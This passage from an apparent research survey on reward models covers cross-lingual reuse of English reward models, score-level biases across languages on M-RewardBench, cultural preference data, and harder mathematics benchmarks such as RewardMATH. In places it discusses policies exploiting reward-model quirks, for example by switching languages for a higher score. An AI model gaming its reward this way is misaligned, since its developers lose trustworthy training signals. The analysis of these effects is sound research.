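Training on mathematics doesn't always transfer this badly. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs of answers from the mathematics board of the StackExchange forum, using votes as labels. The model scored 83.3% on RewardBench, compared with 84.4% for one trained on the whole forum, and the two did equally well at predicting ordinary chat users' preferences. The number of pairs may explain part of the difference from Razin and colleagues' result, and the labels probably matter too. Razin and colleagues' mathematics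 data paired a correct solution with an incorrect one, while forum votes can also reward a clear or complete explanation, which people value in chat as well.

### Do stronger base models resolve the ambiguity?

Clymer and colleagues found that, among reward models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, larger ones did better on the large changes but not on the probing tests. The larger models also shared more of their mistakes with the original language model.

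Wang and colleagues trained reward models with up to 72 billion parameters on up to 15 million forum pairs, and their results are more encouraging. With more data, models of every size got better at spotting well-written answers that were wrong or off-topic. Scores on tests with checkable answers improved mainly for larger models, and scores on tests of subjective preference showed no trend. More data and larger models therefore seem to reduce the influence of superficial polish. But a helpful forum user would also reject an off-topic answer, so these tests can't show which of the two criteria the models learned.

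*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct test. It breaks 842 instructions into separate requirements, and people or checking scripts determined which requirements each answer met. One answer counts as better only if it meets every requirement that the other meets and at least one more. All the answers to an instruction come from the same language model, and annotators removed pairs that differed much in style, so judging by polish helps little. The score is Kendall's correlation, roughly the share of pairs ranked correctly minus the share ranked incorrectly. People scored 0.755, and Gemini 3 Pro, a general language model prompted to judge, scored 0.609. No dedicated reward model exceeded 0.2, which corresponds to ranking about 60% of pairs correctly. Model size may explain some of the gap, since general models with 8 billion parameters scored only 0.09 and 0.23.

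A stronger base model also has its own preferences. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models from either Llama or Gemma on identical preference data and had them score single words as answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement and freedom higher, and the Gemma-based ones ranked words about love and friendship higher. With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. Closing it took roughly 100,000 pairs, and models based on Qwen still differed from both after that many. In the underlying language models, the difference between the families grew with model size. Single words are a narrow test, but the result fits the theorem, since the base model influenced the scores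 that the preference pairs left undetermined.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) returned to methods that read internal representations. They used Llama 3.1 language models rather than reward models, and tested both methods that train on easy labelled examples and methods that use no labels. When the task was to judge whether political statements were true, most methods' labels matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. On mathematics, adding a note that a character agreed with one of the solutions lowered most methods' scores by over 10 points, while changing the tense of a solution lowered most of them by less than 2. Model size helped in one case, where a probe trained only on statements about which number is larger distinguished malicious computer commands from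 safe ones with an AUROC of 87% in the 70-billion-parameter model, against 67% in the 8-billion-parameter one.

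## English reward models used to train models in other languages

Preference data is scarce outside English. A developer who wants a better Turkish assistant can pay Turkish speakers to compare thousands of answers, or translate an English preference dataset and train a Turkish reward model on it. It is far cheaper to score the Turkish answers directly with a reward model trained on English preferences. Researchers call English the source language and Turkish the target language in this case. LeVine and colleagues found that translating summaries lowered one reward model's accuracy by several points, but a less accurate reward model can still improve a policy, so researchers have to test it on a policy to find out whether it does.

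### Summaries and dialogue across languages

*Reuse Your Rewards* (Wu, Balashankar and colleagues, 2024) tested this on summaries in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese, and on dialogue in English, Spanish and Russian. The researchers trained one reward model per language on human judgments in that language, then used each one with policies in every language. People had rated individual summaries as good or bad and compared dialogue answers in pairs. Each policy first learned the task from examples in its own language, and the reward model then improved it through best-of-n or reinforcement learning.

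Judges compared each policy's answers with and without the reward model's help. The win rate is how often they preferred the answers with it, so 50% means no improvement. These are the human win rates for summaries, in percent:

| Language of reward model | English, best-of-n | English, reinforcement learning | Spanish, best-of-n | Spanish, reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
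| German | 61.0 | 64.4 | 64.0 | 64.2 |
| English | 60.9 | 61.4 | 67.4 | 65.9 |
| Spanish | 62.6 | 58.7 | 69.0 | 62.7 |
| Russian | 51.9 | 61.9 | 63.4 | 60.6 |
| Turkish | 61.8 | 63.3 | 66.3 | 64.9 |
| Vietnamese | 52.3 | 66.2 | 61.2 | 64.7 |

All 20 results with a foreign reward model are above 50%. But people judged only 100 examples per combination for best-of-n and 250 for reinforcement learning, so the margins of error are roughly 10 and 6 points, respectively. The table is good evidence that foreign reward models usually help, but it doesn't reliably show which language makes the best one. The same is true of the dialogue results, where a Spanish reward model did better on English than the English one (71.4% against 67.6%), while an English reward model hardly improved Spanish (52.0%, against 56.4% for the native one).

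PaLM-2-L, a much larger language model, judged every combination, and it agreed with people about as often as people agree with one another. In its judgments, best-of-n summaries chosen with the English reward model had higher win rates than those chosen with the native one in all five other languages, including Russian (70.7% against 63.6%) and Turkish (67.2% against 60.4%). Human raters checked only Spanish among these five, and they slightly favored the native reward model. PaLM-2-L also found a few failures, such as a Russian reward model that made English summaries worse, with a win rate of 46.5%.

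Wu and colleagues then translated the human-rated summaries into the target language and trained a reward model on the translations. Averaged over the 30 pairs of different languages, this gave a win rate of 57.5%, compared with 58.8% for reusing the source-language reward model. Most of the difference comes from English. With English as the source, translation averaged 58.7% and reuse 64.7%. With the other five languages as sources, translation averaged about 57.3% and reuse about 57.6%.

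### Are a foreign reward model's quirks harder to exploit?

Surprisingly, a reward model trained in another language sometimes beats one trained in the policy's own language. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because reward models learn word-level quirks. Suppose the Turkish summaries that people preferred happened to contain a certain word. A Turkish reward model may learn to reward that word, and a Turkish policy can then raise its score by using it more often. A German reward model's quirks concern German words, which a Turkish policy rarely writes.

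To test this, the researchers tried to predict each reward model's scores from word counts alone. Word counts explained 65% of the variation in scores when the reward model scored text in its own language and 63% when it scored text in another. The difference is in the predicted direction but very small. A reward model whose scores depend this much on individual words in a foreign language doesn't seem much harder to exploit there.

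Their other evidence isn't much stronger. Foreign reward models beat native ones less often when the native reward model is the judge, which could mean that its scores reflect its own quirks. But in best-of-n, the native reward model's pick is the answer it scores highest, so no other choice from the same answers could score higher. They also cite the weaker results from translated ratings, since a reward model trained on Turkish translations could pick up Turkish quirks. But those quirks should hurt results whatever the source language is, and translation mostly hurt when the source was English.

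The human judgments in the table fit the explanation somewhat better. Reinforcement learning gave each policy about 1,000 updates to exploit a quirk, while best-of-n only chose among answers the policy would have written anyway. In the human judgments, foreign reward models beat the native one in 8 of 10 cases under reinforcement learning and in 3 of 10 under best-of-n. With GPT-4 as the judge, the counts are 4 and 3. Wu and colleagues also checked whether policies that had drifted further from their starting point did worse, and saw no sign of over-optimization, which counts somewhat against an explanation based on overfitting.

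The English reward model may simply have been better than the other five. It was trained on about 14,000 rated summaries, compared with about 8,000 for each other language, and the researchers suspect that its annotators were better too. PaLM-2-L ranked it first under best-of-n even on English summaries, where any advantage of training a reward model in a different language from the summaries should help the other five.

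### Accuracy said little about which reward model would work

A developer who chose a reward model for German by its accuracy on rated summaries would have chosen the wrong one. On German summaries, the German reward model was 71.0% accurate and the English one 62.2%, yet PaLM-2-L preferred the summaries that the English one selected. For each target language, Wu and colleagues ranked the source languages by accuracy and by win rate. Kendall's correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.1, which means that about 55% of pairs of languages were in the same order in both. Neither the structure of the languages nor their share of the pretraining text predicted the win rates.

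Part of the reason may be that accuracy for summaries measures how well the model sorts them individually into good and bad, using one threshold for all texts. If the English reward model scored every German summary too low by the same amount, its accuracy would fall, but its best-of-n choices would stay the same. Nobody tested this, and a shift in score levels couldn't explain the same mismatch in dialogue, where accuracy is based on comparing two answers to the same prompt.

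### Larger preference sets and translated tests

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, used newer models and more data. They collected 86,000 English preference pairs and machine-translated them into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. Then they trained a reward model on each version and tested it on translations of RewardBench. The table compares the pairwise accuracy of a reward model trained in the language of the test ("own") with that of one trained in English:

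| Test language | Llama 3B, own | Llama 3B, English | Qwen 3B, own | Qwen 3B, English | Qwen 7B, own | Qwen 7B, English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spanish | 75.0 | 79.3 | 75.5 | 78.1 | 81.0 | 80.1 |
| Italian | 73.0 | 79.0 | 75.8 | 79.0 | 79.1 | 80.0 |
| Korean | 67.3 | 71.6 | 68.5 | 72.8 | 72.7 | 73.3 |
| Chinese | 65.6 | 70.2 | 69.4 | 72.2 | 69.6 | 70.7 |

English-trained reward models scored higher in every comparison at 3 billion parameters, by an average of 4.8 points with Llama and 3.2 with Qwen. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, their average advantage was only 0.4 points, and the Spanish-trained reward model scored higher in Spanish.

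Results also varied widely between subjects, which the averages don't show. On Chinese, the English-trained Llama model scored 26.7 points higher than the Chinese-trained one on reasoning (79.3% against 52.6%) but 14 points lower on ordinary chat (54.7% against 68.7%). With reasoning left out, the Chinese-trained model was ahead by almost 3 points. The overall score would therefore have misled a developer building a Chinese chat assistant. The English-trained version of the larger Qwen model also did poorly on Chinese chat, scoring 55.0%, barely above chance.

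Machine translation makes all of these figures hard to interpret. The "own language" reward models were trained on translated pairs, so they correspond to Wu and colleagues' translated-data models, not their native ones. An English reward model that beats them may do so because its training data was cleaner. The tests are also translations, and translation seems to have made them worse. All twelve reward models trained on translated data scored higher on the original English RewardBench than on the version in their own language. The Chinese-trained Llama model ranked 86.6% of the reasoning pairs correctly in English and 52.6% in Chinese. Either the base model handles mathematics and code much better in English, or translation obscured the differences between right and wrong answers, which could easily happen when the wrong program may differ from the right one by a single bug.

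### The explanation from preserved representations

Hong and colleagues have a different explanation for the English advantage. They argue that training on English does the least damage to what the base model already knows. To measure the damage, they gave a reward model the same text in five languages and stacked its five final hidden representations as the rows of a matrix. From the singular values of that matrix, σ₁ being the largest, they computed

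f = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + σ₃ + σ₄ + σ₅).

If the model represents all five versions identically, only σ₁ is above zero and f is 1. If the five representations are equally long and at right angles to one another, f is 0.2. The English-trained reward models stayed closest to the base model's f, and the Korean-trained ones moved furthest toward 1. The non-English Llama models collapsed more than the Qwen ones, and training on translated pairs also did more harm to Llama than to Qwen.

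The correlation is suggestive, but f may not measure the right thing. According to Razin and colleagues, what a model learns in one language transfers to another because it represents sentences with the same meaning similarly, so some similarity between translations should help. Greater similarity would do harm if good and bad answers also moved closer together, and f can't detect that because it compares versions of one text. Training on English may also change the model less just because the model had already seen so much of it. Only 8% of the text used to pretrain the Llama 3 models was multilingual.

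Hong and colleagues also used their reward models to train policies. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote four answers to each of 10,000 translated prompts, and a reward model picked the best and the worst. They then trained Qwen on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones without reinforcement learning. With GPT-4o as the judge, training with the English reward model improved the policy in all four languages, by as much as 9.3 points in Spanish. The English reward model tied with the Chinese-trained one in Chinese and beat the target-language reward models in the other three languages. Because the policy wrote its answers directly in the target language, this result depends less on translation than the accuracy figures do.

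Later methods often keep this arrangement. *CroCo* (2026) applies DPO to a policy's own answers in several languages. It uses an off-the-shelf reward model, which it first checks on M-RewardBench, a version of RewardBench in 23 other languages. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) takes its scores from a language model already trained on English preferences. It scores each non-English answer with the English version of the instruction, so the answer doesn't have to be translated.

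### Questions about a particular culture

Reusing an English reward model assumes that a good answer in English would also be good in Turkish. Wu and colleagues expected this assumption to fail for culture-specific requests, where the criteria for a good answer change.

Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025), in *CARE*, collected 3,490 culturally specific questions in Chinese, Arabic and Japanese, on subjects such as social norms and proverbs. Native speakers rated answers from nine language models for cultural appropriateness. The researchers then applied DPO to four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using either these ratings or a translated version of UltraFeedback, the general English preference dataset. They didn't train a separate reward model, so the results concern what the preference data teaches. GPT-4o graded the answers from 1 to 10:

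| Model and language | Before training | Translated general preferences | Native cultural preferences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 9B, Arabic | 5.33 | 5.77 | 5.85 |
| Gemma 2 9B, Chinese | 6.49 | 6.38 | 6.90 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Arabic | 4.62 | 4.85 | 5.06 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Chinese | 7.29 | 7.55 | 7.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Arabic | 3.30 | 3.88 | 3.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Chinese | 3.78 | 4.16 | 4.89 |
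| Mistral 7B, Arabic | 2.11 | 2.22 | 2.39 |
| Mistral 7B, Chinese | 3.53 | 3.31 | 3.61 |

Training on translated preferences improved the answers in six of the eight cases. Training on native preferences improved them in all eight, and did better than training on translated ones in seven. The native preferences had an advantage because the test questions came from the same collection as the training questions, but training on them also helped on most of the outside cultural tests that Guo and colleagues tried.

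HelpSteer3 includes general preferences that people gave on conversations in Chinese, without any translation, and training Gemma on those lowered its Chinese score to 6.13. Bad translation is therefore probably not the main problem. Gemma seems to have needed preferences about Chinese culture, which the general preferences didn't supply.

*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) finds that reward models that write out their judgments rely partly on spurious features when they judge answers about culture. Training them to reason about an answer before judging it reduced this reliance.

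### Languages with little data

Norwegian has about 5 million speakers and no instruction dataset written by native speakers. In *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025) trained a Norwegian policy with reinforcement learning, using a general language model as the judge instead of a trained reward model. The judge, Mistral Nemo, writes rather poor Norwegian. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same starting model directly on translated answers. Five native speakers compared the fluency of the models' outputs. The policy trained with the judge had a win rate of 67.5% against the one trained on translations and 91.8% against the judge.

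They then repeated the training with eight judges, whose own fluency ranged from 39 to 84 on an automatic 100-point scale. The resulting policies all scored between 92 and 94, and their fluency barely correlated with the judge's (0.067). This is probably because the policy learns only from its own answers, which were already fluent, and the judge only chose among them. This may also partly explain why a reward model trained in one language works at all for training policies in another. But all eight judges scored above 86% on a Norwegian reading comprehension test, so the experiment can't show what happens when a judge doesn't understand the language.

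In one example, *Relic* (2025) translated a harmful request, with one safe and one unsafe answer, into Hindi and into Bodo, a language of northeastern India with few digital resources. It then scored the answers with a safety reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B. In Bodo, the model gave the unsafe answer the higher score, so best-of-n would have selected it. We can't tell from a single request how often this happens, but it does show that the results from German or Korean may not extend to languages with few digital resources. As a remedy, *Relic* proposes giving the reward model a few worked examples.

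A policy can improve a lot in a low-resource language when the reward is reliable. In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) trained nine models on puzzles whose answers a program can check, so the reward for a correct answer was equally reliable in every language. Training on Swahili puzzles raised Swahili scores by 32.2 points on average, the largest same-language gain among the 11 languages tested. Training on English puzzles raised them by only 17.3. French scores rose by much closer amounts, 25.6 points after training on French puzzles and 21.8 after training on English ones. So even with a reliable reward, a policy seems to need training in a low-resource language to make the most of it.

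Programs can't check the answers to most requests, so researchers have tried other ways to score them. *SAGA* (2026), which considers preference data the main bottleneck for the smaller Nordic languages, replaces the reward model with a parser that checks grammar and a measure of varied vocabulary. This can make text more correct, but a parser can't measure whether an answer is useful. *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (2026) keeps a learned reward model, training it first on preferences in several Romance languages and then adapting it with a limited number of preference pairs in the target language. Policies trained with such reward models had higher win rates in Catalan and Romanian than those trained the conventional way. The gain was smaller in Slovak, which is not a Romance language, partly because the conventional method already worked well there.

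## The same answers scored in different languages

A reward model can pick the better of two answers in both English and Ukrainian and still give the Ukrainian answers much higher scores. Pairwise accuracy doesn't measure that difference, so researchers testing a reward model in a new language have to check its score levels as well as its rankings. To compare score levels, they need the same answers in many languages.

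Gureja and colleagues built such a set, M-RewardBench, in 2024. They translated RewardBench into 23 languages with Google Translate and had people check the translations. They removed pairs with several translation errors and pairs that only make sense in English, such as a request for words that rhyme with "moon", which left about 2,870 pairs per language. Native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish then judged a sample and, after some corrections, agreed with the benchmark's labels on 94 to 98% of the pairs.

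### Rankings outside English

On average, accuracy was about 3% lower than in English for generative reward models and over 8% lower for scalar ones. The table shows how many points the ten best models lost in each category, with three of them as examples. A negative number is a gain.

| Category | Average of ten | URM Llama 3.1 8B (scalar) | BTRM Qwen 2 7B (scalar) | GPT-4 Turbo (generative) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
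| Chat | 6.22 | 20.80 | 10.25 | 1.55 |
| Hard chat | 5.60 | 8.02 | 4.01 | 3.55 |
| Safety | 5.96 | 3.39 | 11.74 | 3.22 |
| Reasoning | 2.26 | 6.64 | 4.70 | −0.84 |

(The paper's text gives 5.96 for hard chat, but in the table that is the figure for safety.) The average for ordinary chat combines very different results, since the seven generative models lost less than 2 points on average and the other three lost about 17.

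Reasoning suffered least, probably because numbers and program code look much the same in any language. On *MM-Eval* (2024), another multilingual test set, accuracy was also lower in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones in every category compared except reasoning. The pattern isn't universal, since Hong and colleagues' Chinese-trained Llama model lost 34 points on translated reasoning pairs. Gureja and colleagues removed coding tasks that translate badly, which may explain part of the difference.

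A model's accuracy can vary a lot between languages. URM Llama 3.1 8B ranked 79.8% of the Spanish pairs correctly but only 64.0% of the Hebrew pairs, while GPT-4 Turbo stayed between 81.9% (Persian) and 85.2% (French). Some of the lost accuracy comes from the translations, since scores were 1 to 3% lower when Gureja and colleagues used a weaker translation system.

### Score levels

*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) used the same translations to compare scores instead of rankings. The study tested four scalar reward models and also prompted four general language models to rate each answer from 1 to 5. If language made no difference, an answer and its translation would get about the same score.

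The scalar reward models gave their highest average scores to answers in Greek, Hebrew, Arabic and Hindi and their lowest to answers in English. Languages with less text on the web tended to get higher scores. Zhou and colleagues found a Spearman correlation of −0.81 between a language's average score and its share of the pages in Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web. A correlation of −1 would mean that ranking the languages by score exactly reverses their ranking by share of pages. Indonesian is an exception, with less text than French or Spanish but even lower scores. The prompted judges also favored languages such as Hindi over Italian and French, by up to about half a point on the five-point scale.

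One might expect the reverse, since the same models rank answers less accurately in these languages. "Lower-resource" is relative here, because all 23 languages have a fair amount of text online, more than Bodo or Maltese has.

### How a shifted scale changes what a filter accepts

One test question asks why free speech leads to hate speech. The better answer challenges the premise and the worse one accepts it. Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the scalar models, ranked the two correctly in both English and Ukrainian, but gave the worse answer a score of −4.51 in English and 3.57 in Ukrainian.

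Suppose translation raised the better answer's score by the same 8.08 points. Pairwise training doesn't determine this kind of offset, and the ranking wouldn't change. But a filter with a threshold of 0 would block the worse answer in English and let it through in Ukrainian.

Zhou and colleagues measured this effect by setting one threshold for all languages at the median score, so that about half of all answers passed. These are the results for Skywork-Llama-8B on the safety questions:

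| Language | Pairwise accuracy | Acceptance rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English | 93% | 23% |
| Ukrainian | 87% | 67% |

The model's accuracy differed by 6 points between the two languages, so a developer who looked only at accuracy might well use it in both, but its acceptance rates differed by 44 points. Averaged over the four scalar models, the gap between the most and least accepted languages was 43.0 points on hard chat, 36.9 on safety, 33.8 on ordinary chat and 20.1 on reasoning. Even among languages where a model's pairwise accuracy was above 95%, acceptance rates differed by up to 34 points.

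Zhou and colleagues somewhat overstate pairwise accuracy by calling it uniformly high. URM Llama ranked 97% of the English chat pairs correctly and 56% of the Hebrew ones, so an accuracy test alone would have been enough to detect a problem with that model.

### A shifted scale or a flatter one?

The acceptance figures are limited because Zhou and colleagues scored only the rejected answer from each pair. If a reward model is worse at detecting faults in Hindi than in English, bad answers will score higher in Hindi even if the model doesn't score Hindi answers higher in general. Good answers might then score lower in Hindi, because the model is also worse at detecting their merits.

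Suppose a good answer scores 6 in English and a bad one −6, while their Hindi translations score 4 and −4. The ranking is the same, but the bad answer has gained 2 points and the good answer has lost 2. A shift in the whole scale could explain the bad answer's gain, but it would have raised the good answer's score too.

Some of the evidence fits this flatter scale. Scores varied most in English, with a standard deviation of 5.92, and least in Persian, Turkish and Hindi, at about 4.7. English also stood out most on hard chat, where the rejected answers tend to look good despite their faults. Neither observation rules out a shift, which could occur alongside a flatter scale. Scoring the chosen answers as well would help distinguish the two.

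Zhou and colleagues subtracted each language's average deviation from the overall mean, which amounts to giving each language its own threshold. This reduced the average gap in acceptance rates from 33.4 to 11.6 points. But if the scale is flatter rather than shifted, an offset estimated from bad answers would push good Hindi answers down even further. Separate thresholds also would not fully solve the problem, because the spread of scores differs between languages and translation changes the scores of some answers more than others.

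Translation itself might also raise the scores, for instance by smoothing over clumsy phrasing in a bad answer. Only the English answers in the comparison weren't translated, which may partly explain their low scores. Translation can't easily explain why Hindi scores higher than Italian, since both sets of answers were translated. Zhou and colleagues say that professional translators produced M-RewardBench, but Gureja and colleagues, who made it, describe machine translation with human checks.

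### Does uncertainty raise the scores?

Zhou and colleagues suspected that reward models give higher scores to text they find harder to predict. They measured this with the total surprise of an answer under the language model on which each reward model was built:

surprise = −Σ log P(token | the prompt and all earlier tokens)

If a model gives the two tokens of a short answer probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, the answer's total surprise, the sum of the tokens' negative log probabilities, is 0.69 + 2.30 = 2.99. When results were averaged over the four scalar models, languages with higher surprise tended to get higher scores, with a Spearman correlation of 0.81. For individual models the correlation was weaker, from 0.35 to 0.67.

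Total surprise is a doubtful measure of uncertainty, though, because it grows with the number of tokens. Under Llama 3.1 8B, it averaged 9,441 for Hebrew and 3,603 for English, but the average per token was nearly equal, at 33.97 and 33.52. Hebrew's total is higher mainly because the model splits Hebrew text into about 2.6 times as many tokens. Zhou and colleagues argue that dividing by the number of tokens would hide real uncertainty, since text in an unfamiliar language is both harder for the model to predict and split into more tokens. But without that division, uncertainty is hard to distinguish from length, and reward models often score longer answers higher anyway. The values per token are also strangely high, since giving equal probability to each of Llama 3.1's roughly 128,000 possible tokens would produce an average of only about 11.8.

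Zhou and colleagues also measured uncertainty without counting tokens. For two of the prompted judges, they sampled five written judgments of each answer and measured how much the judgments disagreed in meaning. Languages with more disagreement got higher ratings, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.65. This is better evidence for the explanation, though it comes from prompted judges and not from scalar reward models.

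Surprise doesn't fully explain the differences in scores between languages. Italian and Arabic had almost the same total surprise under Llama 3.1 8B (4,873 and 4,853). Yet under URM Llama, the reward model built on it, Arabic scored 0.26 standard units above the model's overall average and Italian 0.32 below, averaged over the four categories. Zhou and colleagues predicted each score from surprise alone and then from surprise and language together. Adding language significantly improved the prediction in 15 of 16 combinations of model and category. For Skywork-Llama-8B on hard chat, surprise alone explained 1.4% of the variation in scores and language alone explained 16.5%.

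More surprising answers should also score higher within a single language. On hard chat, they did so in all 23 languages for BTRM Qwen, but they scored lower in all 23 for URM Llama. Uncertainty may therefore contribute to the differences between languages, but nobody has yet explained why a reward model would score one language higher than another that is equally predictable to it.

### Where the differences are smaller

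*CroCo* found much smaller differences with a newer scalar model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. The model scored a policy's own answers in seven European languages, including English and Danish. The average scores differed by at most about 0.9, compared with a standard deviation of about 6 within each language. If the scores follow a bell curve, a threshold set at the median score would accept a share of answers about 6 percentage points higher in the highest-scoring language than in the lowest.

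This only weakly contradicts the larger gaps. Zhou and colleagues didn't test Danish, and the other languages here, except English, had fairly similar scores in their results too. The policy also wrote new answers in each language instead of translating the same ones. If its Danish was worse than its English, more generous scoring of Danish could have offset the difference in quality.

Reward models sometimes score answers in different languages to the same prompt, as when a policy replies to a Chinese prompt partly in English. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* tested this by keeping the prompt in its original language and translating the answer into ten others. The results varied by reward model. Two favored English, and the more accurate models were generally more consistent across languages. A preference for one language can change which answer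 best-of-n selects, and reinforcement learning could teach a policy to switch languages for a higher score. The higher scores for Hindi and Ukrainian don't show that switching to those languages would raise the score, because they came from translating both the prompt and the answer.

### How far the accuracy gap has closed

Newer reward models rank answers almost as well in other languages as in English. In *MR3*, Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025) trained generative reward models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on 100,000 examples in 72 languages. The mR3 models read an instruction, one or more answers and a list of criteria, then write out their reasoning before giving a score. They learned from reasoning written by a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers kept only examples that the larger model judged correctly both when it worked in English and when it worked in the language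 of the answer, and discarded those that a smaller version of that model always got right.

| Model | English RewardBench | M-RewardBench | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| M-Prometheus 14B | 79.67 | 79.51 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3 14B, no reward training | 89.72 | 88.46 | 1.26 |
| R3, Qwen3 14B trained on English | 91.00 | 88.07 | 2.93 |
| mR3, Qwen3 14B trained on 72 languages | 90.79 | 89.18 | 1.61 |
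| Nemotron-Multilingual 49B | 89.62 | 89.03 | 0.59 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, no reward training | 90.30 | 89.05 | 1.25 |

Most of the progress seems to come from better base models. Before any reward training, Qwen3 14B's accuracy in other languages was within 1.3 points of its English accuracy. Training it on English data widened the gap, and training it on mR3's multilingual data raised accuracy slightly more in English than in the other languages. But multilingual training narrowed the gap for the smallest version, from 3.5 points to 2.1.

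Scalar models have improved too. The best scalar model in Gureja and colleagues' comparison averaged 76.2% on M-RewardBench, and *CroCo* reports 88.2% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. That model averages about 91% on six Western European languages, which implies about 87% on the other languages.

A small gap on M-RewardBench doesn't guarantee good results on other multilingual tests. Nemotron-Multilingual and mR3 scored almost the same on that benchmark, but on MM-Eval they scored 76.3% and 86.1%. Anugraha and colleagues used each model to train a policy with DPO, and the mR3 policy did better on mathematics and general knowledge. But the Nemotron policy did slightly better on open-ended requests in 23 languages, with a win rate of 47.0% compared with 45.2% for the mR3 policy.

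Models that judge accurately across languages can still give different score levels in different languages. Zhou and colleagues also tested Qwen3-32B, a larger model from the family on which mR3 is built, as a prompted judge that reasons before it rates an answer. With one threshold for all languages, its acceptance rates differed between languages by 32.7 points on safety and 29.7 on hard chat. GPT-4.1-mini's rates differed by 19.6 and 14.0 points. Both models date from 2025, and the comparison didn't include any of the strongest current models.

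## Reward models judging mathematics, harder problems and other sciences

A mathematics problem usually has one right answer, so researchers can label solutions as correct or wrong without asking anyone which they prefer. In 2024, chat reward models seemed very good at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and several scored above 95% on RewardBench's mathematics pairs.

### A test that style could solve

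Each of those pairs contains a correct solution written by a person and a wrong one written by GPT-4. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, argue that the two kinds of solution look too different for a fair test. People often skip steps, so the correct solutions tend to be shorter. A reward model could rank most pairs correctly by preferring shorter solutions, without checking any mathematics.

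Kim and colleagues built a harder test, RewardMATH. GPT-4 rewrote the correct solutions, so that they also read like machine-written text. Each one competes with nine wrong solutions, and according to *Confidence as a Reward* (2025) these came from 14 language models. A reward model passes only if it scores the correct solution above all nine. *AceMath* (2024), which introduced a family of mathematics models, compares results on the two tests:

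| Model | RewardBench mathematics (one of two) | RewardMATH (one of ten) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random guessing | 50.0% | 10.0% |
| ArmoRM 8B (chat) | 98.7% | 20.5% |
| Skywork-Reward 8B (chat) | 96.9% | 22.2% |
| InternLM2 7B (chat) | 94.9% | 37.3% |
| GPT-4o, prompted to judge | 72.5% | 26.0% |
| Skywork-o1 7B (mathematics, scores each step) | 78.5% | 51.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 72B (mathematics) | 96.0% | 68.5% |
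| AceMath 72B (mathematics) | 97.1% | 68.9% |

Most of the reward models that Kim and colleagues tested scored around 30% or lower on RewardMATH.

Part of that drop comes from the format. If errors were independent, a reward model that ranks 87.5% of individual pairs correctly would rank all nine pairs correctly only about 30% of the time (0.875⁹).

But the format can't explain all of it. Skywork-Reward ranked 96.87% of the RewardBench pairs correctly. If it did equally well on RewardMATH, it would score any given wrong solution above the correct one 3.13% of the time. It would then make at least one such error among the nine comparisons on at most 9 × 3.13% = 28.2% of problems, and pass at least 71.8%, however its errors were distributed. It passed 22.15%. Its accuracy on individual pairs must therefore have fallen too, to about 85% if the errors were independent and probably lower if they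 clustered on the same problems.

Researchers could separate the two causes by testing reward models on RewardMATH's solutions one pair at a time, which would keep RewardBench's paired format and change only the solutions. In the reWordBench experiments, swapping the format of the final results lowered accuracy on RewardBench's pairs, which already suggests that style accounts for some of the high scores. Neither experiment rules out the possibility that some of RewardMATH's wrong solutions also contain subtler errors than RewardBench's.

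The project page for *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* describes tests that pair the correct solutions from one of the two benchmarks with the wrong solutions from the other. Kim and colleagues used these tests to see which benchmark design best predicts how well a policy will perform, and they conclude that similar-looking solutions and multiple comparisons both help. They also found that most general language models prompted to judge scored near zero on RewardMATH, often because they gave all ten solutions the same mark. This failure differs from being misled by style, because a tie counts as a loss even when the judge doesn't prefer the wrong solutions.

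The Skywork-o1 model, which scores each step, did worse than the chat models on RewardBench and much better on RewardMATH. *AceMath* suggests that human-written solutions leave out steps that such a model relies on. If so, the difference in style that helped the chat models hurt this one.

### Choosing a solution in practice

*AceMath* also tested reward models in the way a developer might use them. Eight language models each wrote eight solutions to every problem. The researchers drew eight of the 64 at random, had the reward model pick one, and averaged the results over 100 draws. For comparison, majority voting takes the most common final answer and needs no reward model. These are the percentages of problems solved:

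| Selection method | GSM8K (grade school) | MATH500 (competition) | OlympiadBench | MMLU STEM (sciences) | Average of seven sets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority voting | 96.2 | 83.1 | 42.7 | 78.2 | 65.0 |
| Skywork-Reward 8B (chat) | 95.6 | 74.2 | 39.1 | 76.5 | 62.3 |
| Skywork-o1 7B (scores each step) | 96.9 | 86.6 | 46.5 | 74.0 | 66.2 |
| AceMath 7B | 96.7 | 85.5 | 46.8 | 80.8 | 67.4 |
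| AceMath 72B | 97.2 | 86.7 | 49.2 | 87.0 | 69.5 |
| Perfect choice | 98.9 | 91.8 | 59.0 | 96.2 | 77.2 |

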